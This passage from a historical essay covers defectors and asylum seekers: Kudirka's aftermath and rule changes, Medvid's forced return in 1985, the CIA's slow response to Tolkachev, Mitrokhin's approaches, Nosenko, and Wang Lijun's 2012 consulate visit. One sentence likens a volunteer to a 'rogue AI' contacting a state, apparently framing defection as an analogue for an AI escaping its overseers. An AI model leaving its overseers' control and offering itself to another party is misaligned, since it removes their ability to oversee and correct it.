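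Neither man stood trial. The Commandant offered not to proceed if both retired at once, and John Volpe, the Secretary of Transportation, then told him to withdraw the charges. Mann quotes Volpe's reasons: the two officers understood their error, they and their families had already suffered from the public criticism, and both were asking to retire. They left the service on 31 January 1971 with punitive letters of reprimand. Commander Eustis got a milder letter and a job ashore.

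Mann drew up four recommendations for the next commander in Eustis's position:

- give the person temporary asylum and keep them in American custody
- find out quickly why they want asylum and whether they are genuine
- report everything to superiors by the fastest means
- keep the person until "competent superior authority" sends instructions

Mann's advice is sensible, but Eustis did most of it and was still ordered to give Kudirka back. Mann thought the final decision belonged to the State Department, but his four steps would not have stopped Brown from making it first.

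### Who may hand an asylum seeker back

The government's new rules dealt with that problem. The State Department issued a regulation on asylum requests in January 1972, and the Department of Defense followed on 3 March with its own version, *Procedures for Handling Requests for Political Asylum and Temporary Refuge* (1972). Under this directive, anyone who asks for asylum at an American base or on a military vessel, in American territory or on the high seas, "will be received". Only the secretary of the military service concerned, or the director of the defense agency, can order their surrender to a foreign government, and must do so personally.

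Under the Navy's earlier regulation, which grew out of the Bennington case of 1894, officers had to refuse all applications except in extreme cases. The 1972 directive kept a similar rule for foreign waters, where officers could offer only temporary refuge. In American waters and on the high seas, officers would now keep the person by default and could hand them back only after a decision from near the top of the Pentagon.

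The directive also gave junior officers an answer for foreign officials who demanded the person back. The senior American present was to say that higher authorities had the case. Eustis could have used that answer when the Soviet captain's letter arrived. Officers also had to report a request by the fastest means as soon as it seemed imminent, and the report had to reach the State Department. On the Vigilant, they would have had to do this when Pakos first radioed Boston.

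The Navy put the main rule even more strongly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Granting of asylum and temporary refuge* (2002), an asylum seeker in American territory or on the high seas may "under no circumstances" be surrendered without the personal direction of the Secretary of the Navy or higher authority. The rule sets no criteria for the Secretary's decision and relies on the Secretary having more time, better lawyers and more to lose than a captain in Boston.

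The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Handling Requests for Asylum and Temporary Refuge* (2010) replaced the 1972 directive. It allows people to seek asylum only within the United States. Elsewhere, including "territorial seas and international waters", the senior officer "may" grant temporary refuge after considering the safety of the unit. He can apparently also refuse it, which makes the instruction weaker than the 1972 directive, which did not allow refusal on the high seas. Once he has granted refuge, only the head of the service or someone higher can end it. The 2010 instruction also has counterintelligence officers screen each applicant for useful information, so the person's value is considered early.

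### Medvid's night ashore

The military rules did not cover the Border Patrol, which belonged to the Justice Department's Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS). Under the INS's own "immediate action" procedure, officers who met a possible asylum seeker from a communist country were supposed to contact their regional and central offices and the State Department.

At about 7 p.m. on 24 October 1985, Miroslav Medvid, a Ukrainian electrician on the Soviet grain ship Marshal Konev, jumped into the Mississippi near New Orleans and swam ashore. Like Kudirka, he probably had little intelligence value. His legal position was even better than Kudirka's because he had reached dry land. Two congressional inquiries reconstructed what happened next, one by the Senate Subcommittee on Immigration and Refugee Policy (*The Miroslav Medvid Incident*, 1986) and one by the Commission on Security and Cooperation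 in Europe, an agency Congress had created to monitor the Helsinki human rights accords (*The Miroslav Medvid Incident*, 1987).

Medvid asked for the police by writing "policia" and "USSR" on an old envelope for a jeweller's nephew. The nephew drove him to a New Orleans police station, where nobody could understand him and the desk officer guessed that he was Polish or German. By 11 p.m. two Border Patrol agents, Ernest Spurlock and Joseph Bashaw, had him at their own station, and Spurlock telephoned Irene Padoch, a Ukrainian interpreter in New York. Medvid told her, "At last! Somebody understands me!"

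The call lasted nearly an hour, and Spurlock and Padoch disagree about the most important point, whether Medvid said he wanted political asylum. Padoch told investigators that Medvid had jumped because he wanted "to live in an honest country", and that he said "Oh, yes!" when she asked whether he wanted asylum. Spurlock said he asked two or three times, and that Padoch kept telling him no, Medvid just did not want to go back to the ship. Both agree that she told him to write down "political and moral reasons". That phrase, which was Padoch's wording rather than Medvid's, went onto the arrest form.

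Padoch's behaviour the next morning supports her account. Before she knew anyone had sent Medvid back, she telephoned a Ukrainian-American acquaintance in Louisiana to find help for a young man who wanted to defect. She also told her INS supervisor that he had asked for political asylum. But Spurlock may not have understood that Medvid had asked for it. The line was bad, each found the other's accent difficult, and by her own account Padoch did not pass on everything Spurlock said. Newspapers reported that Medvid had said no because he thought "asylum" meant a mental hospital, but Padoch denied this to the Senate. The Senate Subcommittee on Immigration and Refugee Policy decided it was unclear whether he had sought asylum. Oberdorfer, a federal judge who heard a lawsuit over the case, wrote that he had.

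Spurlock had a Soviet citizen who refused to go back to his ship and a form that gave political reasons, which was enough to see that something was wrong even without the word "asylum". But he told Padoch that he could not keep Medvid unless Medvid asked for asylum. The military default was the opposite, since a naval officer needed the Secretary's order to give someone back. Spurlock concluded that Medvid was "just another ship-jumper" and called no superior. Neither agent knew of the immediate action procedure.

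Bashaw asked the ship's American agents to collect Medvid. Their operations manager, Thomas Richard, said this was a mistake and that Bashaw should check with his supervisor. Bashaw replied that Medvid wanted to go back. Richard gave in because his firm faced a $1,000 fine if it disobeyed a Border Patrol order.

Medvid kissed Spurlock's hand as he left. Timothy Maloz, who drove him, thought Medvid probably had no idea where he was going. When the launch reached the Marshal Konev and a Soviet officer spoke to him, Medvid screamed and clung to the railing, then jumped into the river and swam about fifty yards to the bank. The officer tackled him there and Maloz held his legs. Six or seven Soviet sailors carried him back to the ship. The Heritage Foundation's *It's Time for a Senate Probe of U.S. Handling of Political Asylum* says the Border Patrol helped carry him, but both congressional reports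 place only the shipping agents and the launch's pilot at the scene.

### Getting him back

At about 2 a.m., Jack Rasmussen, an INS official, overheard talk on a dock about a Russian seaman who had been forced back onto his ship. He waited until morning to look into it. Around midday he found the file, read the words "political and moral reasons" and told his boss, "We've got problems!" The State Department learned of the case at about 2:40 p.m. New Orleans time, more than twelve hours after Medvid was returned to the ship.

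From then on, officials behaved much as if the military rules applied to them. Border Patrol agents boarded the ship that afternoon and refused to leave. They found Medvid asleep or unconscious in the infirmary, with one arm bandaged and his hands and feet tied with towels. The captain said that Medvid had cut himself with a broken light bulb and that the crew had sedated him. Louis Sell, from the State Department's Soviet desk, arrived late that evening and told the Soviets that the Americans would stay until they got Medvid, and the crew took away the Americans' toilet seat.

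The Coast Guard moved two cutters into position. Armed Customs agents had orders to "use whatever force is necessary to prevent departure of the ship", almost the words Captain Brown had used in 1970 to send a man back. The next day John Whitehead, the acting secretary of state, telephoned the Soviet ambassador with an ultimatum. According to his script, the United States would remove the seaman itself if he had not left the ship by noon on 27 October. A hurricane caused a delay, and officials approved a plan to storm the ship, which had declared three hunting rifles and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. Several people told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that the raid had been within a few hours of starting. On 28 October the Soviets let Medvid leave for an interview.

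By then he had spent more than three days in Soviet hands. Laura Dietrich, who oversaw asylum matters at the State Department, had dealt with about 25,000 cases a year for more than three years, but never one in which the applicant was back in his own government's custody. An ordinary INS asylum interview on the first night could have established what Medvid wanted, but now American diplomats had to negotiate for that interview with the government he had tried to leave.

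### Two interviews and a signature

Medvid had already told Sell on 26 October, in the ship's infirmary, that he wanted to return to the Soviet Union. Sell said this did not count because the interview had to take place off the ship.

The first formal interview took place on 28 October aboard the Coast Guard cutter Salvia. Two Soviet consular officials, the captain and the ship's doctor sat in the room with the Americans. Medvid felt sick soon after the interview began and rested for about half an hour. Sell then told him that he could stay in the United States, and that the Soviets would leave at once if he chose to. Medvid slowly finished a glass of iced water and answered that there were many places in the world, "but home is best".

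Officials in Washington found this too ambiguous, and told Sell to take him ashore for a night's sleep. The Soviets objected until Sell stood before them with eight Border Patrol officers carrying nightsticks. Medvid slept for about six hours at a nearby naval base, where one Soviet official was allowed to stay in the next room. On the morning of 29 October an Air Force psychiatrist, William Hunt, examined him at length, and at noon Sell asked him much the same questions. Medvid said again that he wanted to go home. He signed a statement that he was returning voluntarily, after he and the Soviet consul had both asked for changes to the wording, and walked up the gangplank that evening.

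Sell thought Medvid's choice to go home was real, and his reasons deserve some weight. Medvid had watched the Americans overrule the Soviets several times, so he could see who was in control. He did not change his story when he was alone with Sell. He talked repeatedly about his mother and father, and he became more insistent about going home over time.

### Was the choice free?

Critics said that the Soviets had drugged Medvid. The ship's doctor told the Navy physician, James Caruthers, that he had given Medvid sedatives on 25 October and a painkiller the next day. Caruthers and Hunt examined him on 28 October and found no sign of drugs affecting his mind, but they took no blood or urine samples. Hunt argued that blood and urine tests could not show how impaired a person was, and that clinical examination was the better guide. His argument seems fair on the question of whether Medvid could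 think clearly. But a test might have shown what the Soviets had given him and whether they had told the truth about it, which would have helped in judging their treatment of him.

The complaint about language was weaker. Padoch had spoken Ukrainian with Medvid, while the later interviews were in Russian, and some Ukrainian-Americans thought being questioned in Russian intimidated him. But the State Department's interpreter, Ross Lavrov, spoke both languages. He tried a few questions in Ukrainian, and Medvid switched back to Russian after two or three words.

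A few people, including the jeweller who had first met Medvid, believed the Soviets had sent an impostor to the interviews. But Spurlock had identified Medvid in the infirmary on 25 October, and other agents who saw him there recognised him later. Sell also pointed out that an impostor would hardly have given such an ambiguous answer. Fingerprints could have settled the question, since the Border Patrol had taken Medvid's on the first night. Sell did not take them again because he did not want to frighten him.

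The Senate Subcommittee on Immigration and Refugee Policy thought it "quite possible, and indeed probable" that the Soviets had threatened to retaliate against Medvid's family. It still accepted his answer because it held that threats alone did not stop him from making a rational decision. This confuses being able to reason with being free to choose, since a man who gives in to a threat against his parents may be reasoning perfectly well. Hunt made an argument similar to the subcommittee's when he noted that courts usually hold people with manic depression to their contracts. But courts also release people from contracts signed under duress.

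The interview could have been arranged better. The Senate subcommittee defended the presence of Soviet officials partly because, if the United States shut them out, the Soviets could shut out American diplomats when Soviet officials questioned Americans. That is a sensible reason for a consular policy, but it doesn't make an answer given in front of Soviet officials more reliable. Still, a private interview could not have protected Medvid's parents, and he might have given the same answer.

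Medvid's actions before the Soviets had him back are therefore better evidence of what he wanted. He jumped into the Mississippi twice in one night, the second time after seeing who was waiting for him. Hunt thought the first jump was an impulse rather than a political act, and he may have been right about the motive. But the second jump is hard to explain unless Medvid was afraid of going back, and protecting people who fear punishment is a large part of what refugee law is for.

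Medvid's later account also suggests that he had wanted to defect. In February 2001, by then a Catholic priest, he came to Washington to see Jesse Helms, the senator who had tried to keep him in the country, and told him what had happened on board the freighter. The Washington Examiner's *Jesse Helms, Vindicated* (2001) calls the visit "grateful" and describes Medvid as having wished to defect. He would have had little reason to thank Helms if he had wanted to go home. But the meeting came fifteen years later, and he could have wanted to stay on 24 October and then decided on the 29th to go back for his parents' sake.

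### Congress, the courts and the Geneva summit

Spurlock's form already gave a reason for Medvid's jump. But in the INS's first public explanations, its spokesman, Duke Austin, said that he did not know why Medvid had jumped and that perhaps he had seen "a good-looking Louisiana Cajun on the beach", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Sailor Was Asked Immediately if He Wished to Defect*.

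The Marshal Konev stayed in American waters for at least a week after Medvid signed his statement, so there was still time to ask him again. Helms's Agriculture Committee subpoenaed him. *Medvid by Medvid v. Lambert* (Feldman, 1985) records that people acting on his behalf also asked a federal court in New Orleans to stop the ship. The ship sailed anyway. The head of the INS later said that federal courts had turned down nine actions over the case.

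Senator Gordon Humphrey argued that nothing Medvid said after his forced return should count, because the Soviets had probably coerced him. He also said that immigration rules required officials to delay a foreigner's departure if there was doubt that he was leaving voluntarily, or if a congressional committee wanted him for an investigation. The Justice Department replied that the Senate had to enforce its own subpoenas through the courts, which would have required a resolution that the Senate never passed. It added that holding Medvid against his express wishes would have been wrong. This objection was serious, but it assumed that his wishes were his own, which was the point in dispute.

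The two inquiries came to different conclusions. The Senate subcommittee called the later interviews "conclusive". The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe listed both the INS's failure to prevent Medvid's departure and the Attorney General's deference to the State Department among the "infractions" in the case. Humphrey, who had drafted the legislation behind the second inquiry, told Stars and Stripes (1987) that the inquiry confirmed "amateurish bungling" at the bottom and "outright violations of law" at the top.

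President Reagan was due to meet the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva three weeks after Medvid's return, and critics suspected that officials had let Medvid go to protect the summit. There is little evidence for this. Spurlock and Bashaw denied that anyone had told them to send him back, and no evidence emerged that anyone had, although telephone records that might have settled the question no longer existed. Sell and his superiors testified that the summit did not come up in their discussions. They had an interest in saying so, but their conduct supports their account. Officials who wanted above all to avoid a quarrel with Moscow would hardly have surrounded a Soviet ship and planned to storm it. The summit could still have made them readier to accept Medvid's second "no", but nobody has produced a document or witness to show that it did.

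### What the rules had not fixed

Kudirka's case had exposed three weaknesses: an officer had made a decision he was too junior to make, Washington had learned of it too late, and keeping the man was not the default. The military rules addressed all three, but only for the armed services. A Border Patrol agent could still send a Soviet citizen back in the middle of the night without telling anyone. Officials had done almost nothing for Kudirka in 1970, but once the State Department knew about Medvid, they were prepared to take him off a Soviet ship by force.

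The INS's procedure had failed because it depended on an agent recognising an asylum seeker. An INS task force called the procedure "fundamentally sound", but Spurlock and Bashaw testified that they would not have applied it to Medvid even if they had known about it. In May 1986, the INS began requiring agents to report every case in which it was making a Soviet citizen leave, whether or not the person had mentioned asylum. Under that rule, Spurlock's misunderstanding with Padoch would probably not have mattered, because someone senior would have heard of Medvid before he left the station.

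The INS also improved its lists of interpreters and its training. But the reforms that the Senate subcommittee described did not cover how to judge whether someone was going home freely. They left open whether the origin state's officials should be in the room, how long to wait after those officials had held the person, and how to interpret the answer of someone who declined to stay but had parents at home. American officials had to make that judgment again in 2012, when they said that the police chief Wang Lijun had left their consulate in China "of his own volition".

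## Adolf Tolkachev and Vasili Mitrokhin, volunteers the CIA first turned away

Distrust had little to do with the return of Kudirka and Medvid. A State Department official wondered whether Kudirka was a provocation, but he did not make the decision, and neither sailor claimed to know any secrets. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, and Vasili Mitrokhin, a retired KGB archivist, both had very valuable secrets to offer. American officials repeatedly turned Tolkachev away, largely because they feared the KGB had sent him, and they reportedly turned Mitrokhin away too.

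### Telling a volunteer from a provocation

An officer usually can't tell from a stranger's note alone whether the writer is genuine. A rival service can give a false volunteer a plausible job, a grievance and some true information to hand over. A genuine volunteer may refuse to give his name in case the wrong person reads the note. The State Department's 2009 walk-in guidance warned embassies about provocateurs. A state that heard from a rogue AI would have similar doubts about its sincerity.

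*Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) describes how the KGB regularly sent false volunteers, which the CIA called "dangles", to the agency's officers in Moscow. The KGB used dangles to identify Americans who worked for the CIA, so that the Soviet government could expel them, and to learn how the agency operated. Royden, a retired senior CIA counterintelligence officer, wrote this history for the agency's own journal from its operational files.

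Communist services had also run much larger deceptions. In a later article, *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (2011), Royden describes the Trust, a supposed opposition group that the Soviet secret police controlled in the 1920s. Several Western intelligence services secretly supported it before the police arrested its leaders. Between 1948 and 1952 the Polish security service ran a similar deception through WiN, a resistance organisation with American and British backing.

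Turning away a genuine volunteer is also a mistake, but a less visible one. The host state loses whatever he knew, and his own side may catch him while he looks for another way to make contact. The officer who ignored him will usually never find out what he missed, whereas an officer who meets a provocateur may be sent home within days. Services therefore probably refuse more often than they should.

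### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 strangers approach the CIA in a hostile capital over several years, and that 5 are genuine and 95 are provocateurs. The CIA gains 15 points from meeting each genuine volunteer and loses 1 point, in expelled officers and exposed methods, from meeting each provocateur. If it meets all 100, it gains 75 points and loses 95. It would do better to refuse everyone, even though the gain from one genuine volunteer is fifteen times the loss from one provocateur.

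Meeting strangers is worthwhile only if pV > (1 − p)C, where p is the share who are genuine, V is the value of meeting a genuine one and C is the harm from meeting a false one. If V is 15 and C is 1, p must be above one in sixteen, or 6.25 percent.

The CIA could improve these odds by asking for a sample of secrets serious enough to hurt the Soviet Union. Suppose 4 of the 5 genuine volunteers provide one, but the KGB gives up such material for only 10 of its 95 provocateurs. If the CIA meets only those 14 people, it gains 60 points and loses 10. It could also expose less by replying, for example, by telephone. If that halved the loss from each provocateur, answering all 100 would gain 75 points and lose 47.5.

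The 15-point value is an average and may be badly wrong, because most genuine volunteers know little and a few know a great deal. If one of the five were worth 500 points, meeting everyone would gain 560 points and lose 95. A service that has the typical volunteer in mind will overlook how much one exceptional volunteer could be worth.

The share of genuine volunteers is even harder to estimate, especially for a service that refuses everyone and so never learns which ones were genuine. *The Monster Plot* (1976), a CIA study by the former senior officer John Hart, found that almost all the agency's important sources inside the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered. One was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who supplied information that proved critical in the Cuban missile crisis. In 1960 he had to pass letters to two American students and two businessmen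 before anyone accepted his offer. Hart's finding means that a service that refuses volunteers gives up most of its best agents. But it does not show what share of volunteers are genuine, which an officer needs to know when deciding whether to respond to one.

### Tolkachev's approaches, 1977–78

One evening in January 1977, the CIA's chief in Moscow was waiting at a petrol station that diplomats used when a middle-aged Russian asked him in English whether he was an American. When the chief said yes, the man put a folded note on the car seat and left. In it, he asked to "discuss matters" in confidence with an American official, and he sketched two possible meeting places and a spot where a parked car could serve as a signal. He did not give his name or say what he knew.

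CIA headquarters decided not to reply. It had several operations planned in Moscow for the coming months and did not want a provocation to disrupt them. Cyrus Vance, the incoming secretary of state, was about to visit, and the new Carter administration wanted no trouble with the Soviets. Nothing in the note suggested that the man had access to secrets.

On 3 February Tolkachev came up to the chief's car near the embassy, where high snow banks hid him from the Soviet guards, and dropped in a second note. Two weeks later he delivered a third. He wrote that he understood the fear of a provocation, that he was an engineer in a "closed enterprise", and that he had left out details about himself because he worried about how the Americans would handle his letters. The chief wanted to park where the note suggested so that Tolkachev could pass him a letter identifying himself, but headquarters forbade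 even that. In May Tolkachev banged on the car to get the chief's attention, and the chief ignored him.

In December he saw someone getting out of a car with American plates at a market and begged them to deliver a letter, which this time included two typed pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. It reached Gardner Hathaway, the new CIA chief in Moscow. The man wrote that he wanted to do "what Belenko did", meaning Viktor Belenko, a pilot who had flown a MiG-25 fighter to Japan the year before.

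Hathaway urged headquarters to let him reply. Headquarters tentatively agreed while specialists assessed the two pages, but refused in early January 1978. The Soviets had expelled an American official a week earlier, and the CIA did not want to lose another officer after having to send two home in 1977 when their cases came to light. The specialists found the information highly interesting but unlikely to do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union, and headquarters apparently would not risk a meeting for less.

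The requirement makes some sense as a test of whether a volunteer is genuine. The KGB could let a provocateur hand over interesting material to make him convincing, but not material that would seriously hurt the Soviet Union. But a careful volunteer will also hold back his best material until he knows who is reading it.

*The Billion Dollar Spy* (Dujmovic, 2016), a review of David Hoffman's book about the case, adds that Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, had ordered a halt to operations in Moscow. Turner put little value on human spies and wanted to avoid embarrassing incidents. That helps explain why headquarters was still refusing in January 1978. But Turner took office in March 1977, after the first three notes, so headquarters was already cautious before he arrived.

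### What changed headquarters' mind

In February 1978 the Pentagon happened to send the CIA a memo expressing great interest in Soviet aircraft electronics and weapons control systems, the subjects of the man's two typed pages. The memo raised the value of what he could offer if he was genuine, but it was not evidence that he was.

On 16 February he gave Hathaway and his wife another note, with more intelligence. He described a "vicious circle" in which he was afraid to write down much about himself, and the Americans were afraid to contact him without that information. So he wrote down all but two digits of his telephone number. At a set time he would stand in line at a certain bus stop holding two pieces of plywood, each showing one of the missing digits. Hathaway's wife drove past and took down the numbers. Anyone who intercepted the note would have had only part of the number, and the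 CIA did not have to meet him to get the rest.

Headquarters now agreed to a reply, thirteen months after the approach at the petrol station. John Guilsher, a Russian-speaking CIA officer, called twice from a public telephone, but the man's wife answered and he hung up. On 1 March the man found the Hathaways again and gave them eleven handwritten pages, this time with his name, Adolf Tolkachev, his address and his place of work. He wrote that he had spent "hours and hours" walking the streets in search of diplomats' cars, and that he would give up if this attempt failed. Guilsher reached him by telephone four days later.

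Even then headquarters moved slowly. In August the CIA left instructions for Tolkachev in a dirty mitten beside a telephone booth, and in September he mailed three letters containing intelligence in invisible writing. Those letters finally persuaded senior managers that he was genuine. Guilsher first met him on 1 January 1979. They walked around Moscow for forty minutes, and Tolkachev handed over 91 pages of notes.

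Royden thinks the CIA had "a variety of good reasons" for its caution. That seems right about Tolkachev's first note, which gave headquarters almost no basis for judging him. The refusal to park a car after the third note is harder to defend. Parking the car could have helped the KGB confirm who worked for the CIA, but it would have been much less risky than a meeting and might have given the CIA his name a year earlier. Headquarters seems to have treated any reply as nearly as dangerous as a meeting. When it did reply, it used public telephones and hidden packages, which it could also have used in 1977 if it had asked Tolkachev for a way to reach him.

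### What Tolkachev was worth

In March 1979 a senior military official who had read Tolkachev's first large delivery wrote to the director of central intelligence that complete documentation on weapons not yet fully in service was "of incalculable value". That May, military representatives at a CIA seminar said Tolkachev had saved them up to five years of research and development. By December the US Air Force had reversed its plans for a multimillion-dollar electronics package in one of its newest fighters because of what he supplied. Dujmovic reports an Air Force estimate that his intelligence saved about $2 billion in research and development. For his work in 1979, the CIA agreed to pay him as much as the US president earned, and more for each later year. It would hold most of the money for him in America.

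The people who praised Tolkachev had received his intelligence and were defending budgets that depended on it, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But they also changed weapons programmes because of his intelligence, which is stronger evidence of its value than their praise.

Tolkachev was probably genuine, though Ben Fischer, a former CIA historian, still maintains that he was a KGB deception. The military official who wrote in March 1979 said that Tolkachev's information agreed fully with what the United States already had from photographs and intercepted communications. The information also helped American engineers defeat Soviet radar, which would be an odd result for a KGB deception. Dujmovic reports that one of Fischer's arguments is that Tolkachev worked too far from his flat to have photographed documents at home at lunchtime. Hoffman, who had lived in Moscow as a newspaper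 correspondent, found that Tolkachev could easily have done so.

### An agent who stayed in place

Tolkachev never defected. He stayed at his institute and passed secrets to the CIA for about seven years. Belenko had defected, but Tolkachev told the CIA in 1980 that he had never considered leaving the Soviet Union. He called himself "a dissident at heart". The authorities had executed his wife's mother in 1938 and sent her father to a labour camp.

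CIA headquarters quickly agreed to offer Tolkachev and his family an escape, but hoped to delay their departure for several years to make the most of his access. In June 1980 he asked the CIA to start preparing the escape as soon as possible. By April 1983 he would not take the envelope containing the plan. His wife had said she would miss Moscow too much, his son did not want to leave his friends, and Tolkachev would not go without them. He refused again in April 1984, a year after a leak investigation at his institute had frightened him so badly that he put a poison pill under his tongue whenever his boss sent for him. The KGB arrested him in 1985, after Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer, betrayed him. The Soviet government executed him the following year.

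In 1977 the CIA was refusing Tolkachev a secret working relationship, so nobody had to consider where he would live or whether Moscow would demand him back. Vance's visit and the expulsions raised diplomatic concerns, but only because Tolkachev might have been a provocateur, since a genuine volunteer whom the CIA handled well would have caused no incident.

### Mitrokhin at the British embassy

Mitrokhin worked for the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate from 1948 to 1984, mostly in its archives. In 1972 he began overseeing the move of about 300,000 files to a new headquarters outside Moscow. He took notes on the files for twelve years and carried the notes out in his jacket, shoes and socks, according to *The Spy in the Archive* (Ericson, 2025), a review of Gordon Corera's book of that name. He hated the KGB and wanted to publish its secrets.

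The Intelligence and Security Committee's *The Mitrokhin Inquiry Report* (2000) gives the fullest official account of what Mitrokhin did with the notes. The committee, a group of British parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, met him and saw the relevant government papers. On 24 March 1992 he walked into the British embassy in a Baltic capital that the committee did not name and said he had written several volumes about KGB activities abroad. The staff thought he was serious and asked him to come back in two weeks.

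When he did, a team from MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, was there to interview him. He gave them his full name and ten envelopes containing more than 2,000 closely typed pages. One volume listed hundreds of KGB agents and contacts in the United States by codename, with enough detail to identify most of them. He returned with more material, and in October MI6 got the foreign secretary's permission to bring him and his family out of Russia, and then did so.

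Mitrokhin, unlike Tolkachev, defected. He had been retired for eight years, and MI6 had no reason to keep him in place once it had his notes.

### What is known about the American refusal

The committee's only evidence that the Americans had turned Mitrokhin away is his own remark, at the April interview, that he had "unsuccessfully offered the documents to the Americans". The published text has a deletion immediately afterwards. The committee took the remark from a paper that MI6 sent to the foreign secretary on 1 May 1992, within weeks of the interview. The published report doesn't say which American embassy he went to, whom he saw or why they refused.

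In a review of Corera's book in the CIA's journal, Ericson, a CIA officer who writes under a pen name, treats the refusal as fact and calls it "embarrassing mishandling". The review carried a notice that its opinions and statements of fact were the author's. Ericson is unlikely to have accused his own agency of this in its journal if he thought it untrue, but he may have relied on Corera's account.

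The more detailed versions do not agree. In *Operation Duffel Bag*, another review of Corera's book, Rayfield writes that Mitrokhin arrived at the American embassy in Riga with a bag full of papers and left without a hearing. Nagorski, in *‘The Spy in the Archive’ Review*, refers to more than one American embassy and says officials feared that he was a plant or an opportunist. According to the Observer Research Foundation (2005), an Indian think tank, a CIA officer in Riga consulted headquarters before turning him down. Rayfield also dates the family's escape two years later, which does not fit the committee's chronology.

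It is fairly safe to say that American officials turned Mitrokhin away in the Baltic in early 1992. Distrust is a plausible reason, but the published documents do not establish it. If the CIA officer consulted headquarters, the case resembles Tolkachev's. If nobody gave Mitrokhin a hearing, he may have been turned away through carelessness at the front desk, without anyone really judging whether he was genuine.

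Mitrokhin can't have looked promising. By Nagorski's account he dressed like a poor peasant, and his papers were his own notes, which anyone with a typewriter could have made up. But listening to him would have been far less risky for the Americans than answering Tolkachev, because Latvia and Lithuania were now independent and Russia could not expel American diplomats from them. The British risked only a few hours of a diplomat's time and a trip for an interview team. Even if only one such visitor in several hundred were genuine, a first conversation would probably have been worthwhile.

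### What Mitrokhin was worth

The CIA later called Mitrokhin's material "the biggest CI [counterintelligence] bonanza of the postwar period". According to Judd (2025), who reviewed Corera's book for The Spectator, it led to 3,500 reports that identified about 1,000 KGB agents, and the British shared the reports with 36 countries. In the United States, the material started or revived investigations of Robert Lipka, who had worked for the National Security Agency, and George Trofimoff, a colonel in the Army Reserve. The British government told Parliament that the information was "uniquely valuable" and its authenticity beyond doubt (Hansard, 2000).

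Ericson finds the CIA's refusal of Mitrokhin "almost inexplicable" because the agency was then hunting for a Soviet spy in its own ranks, who turned out to be Aldrich Ames. Mitrokhin could hardly have named Ames, since his notes stopped in 1984 and Ames began spying for the KGB in 1985, but the CIA could not have known that without reading the notes.

Turning Mitrokhin away did the United States little harm, because he went to one of its closest allies and MI6 let the CIA join in the debriefings. This was lucky, since he could have given up, or Russian border guards could have searched his bag. If Tolkachev had stopped trying, the United States would have lost him entirely, because he wanted to work only for the Americans. He wrote that no sum of money would have made him approach, for example, the Chinese embassy.

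### Cherepanov, Nosenko and the harm suspicion can do

In November 1963, Alexandr Cherepanov, a former KGB officer, gave an American couple in the Soviet Union about a hundred pages of secret KGB material to take to the US embassy. The senior diplomat there decided that it was a provocation and had the papers returned to the Soviet foreign ministry, although the CIA's station chief photographed them first. The KGB investigated, and the Soviets executed Cherepanov, who would have been much safer if the embassy had done nothing. Royden writes in his 2011 article that an exhaustive CIA review years later found that Cherepanov had been genuine.

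Much of what the CIA knew about Cherepanov's fate came from Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who had offered his services in Geneva in 1962 and defected in January 1964. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, thought Nosenko was a provocateur too. Angleton relied on Anatoliy Golitsyn, an earlier KGB defector who said the KGB was running a vast deception and would send false defectors to discredit Golitsyn himself.

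The CIA kept Nosenko isolated and interrogated him for more than three years. The officer who gave him his first lie-detector test said his superiors had told him beforehand that Nosenko was a fake and that the aim was to break Nosenko's story. MuckRock, which publishes government records, reports that the unsanitised version of Hart's study mentions a list of options for dealing with Nosenko, including secret execution. In 1968 the CIA's Office of Security concluded that he was genuine. By then he had supplied information on about 2,000 KGB officers and 300 of their agents or contacts. According to The Washington Times (2023), Leonard McCoy, a CIA officer who had argued for Nosenko since 1965, wrote that Nosenko had damaged Soviet intelligence "more than all the other KGB defectors combined".

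Part of Angleton's mistake was misjudging the odds that a defector was a plant. Hart found no case in which the Soviet Union had successfully infiltrated a major non-communist government with an acknowledged Soviet citizen, let alone one from its intelligence services. False volunteers were common on the streets of Moscow, but they put few of the KGB's secrets at risk. To plant a real officer in America, the KGB would have had to let Americans question him for years.

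The worse mistake was to let no evidence count in Nosenko's favour. Intelligence officers normally check a source against independent sources, but Angleton and his followers instead took agreement between sources as a sign that the KGB controlled them all. When Nosenko suggested two Soviet diplomats whom the CIA might recruit, the CIA already had separate information that both might be open to an approach, and sceptical officers held this against them. In the worked example, this is like deciding that provocateurs will pass the sample test as often as genuine volunteers. The CIA then learns nothing from the test and goes on refusing.

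Hart asked how many more Soviet agents and defectors the CIA might have gained by encouraging the people who approached it, and answered, "Nobody knows." The agency forced Angleton to retire in December 1974, two years before Tolkachev's first note. By then the CIA had officers in Moscow who wanted to answer volunteers, but headquarters held them back, mainly because it feared more officers would be expelled.

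## Wang Lijun at the US consulate in Chengdu, 2012

Wang Lijun easily got a hearing when he came to the American consulate in Chengdu on 6 February 2012, whereas Tolkachev had needed more than a year to convince the CIA that he was worth answering. Wang was a vice-mayor of Chongqing, a huge city in south-western China, and had run its police until four days earlier. He was so well known that a television drama had been made about him. He told the diplomats that his life was in danger and that the wife of one of China's most powerful politicians was involved in a murder. The next night he left with officials from Beijing, who took him into custody.

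The politician was Bo Xilai, the Communist Party chief of Chongqing, who hoped to join the nine men at the top of the Party. Wang had led Bo's campaign against organised crime, in which the police arrested thousands of people. In November 2011 Neil Heywood, a British businessman with ties to the Bo family, died in a Chongqing hotel. The city's police told the British consulate that he had died from drinking too much. A Chinese court later found that Bo's wife, Gu Kailai, had murdered Heywood, and Wang had helped to cover it up. Wang and Gu then fell out. In late January 2012 Wang told Bo that Gu was a suspect in Heywood's death, and Bo slapped him. On 2 February Wang lost his post as police chief, and within days the Chongqing authorities were investigating three of his close colleagues.

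### Thirty-three hours

Wang had requested the meeting as vice-mayor. He arrived at 2:31 p.m. on 6 February and left at 11:35 p.m. on 7 February, according to a summary of the case against him by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in China Daily's *Details of the trials of Wang Lijun* (2012). He talked briefly about the environment, education and science, which were part of his new job. He then said he was in danger because of the crimes he had investigated, and asked for shelter.

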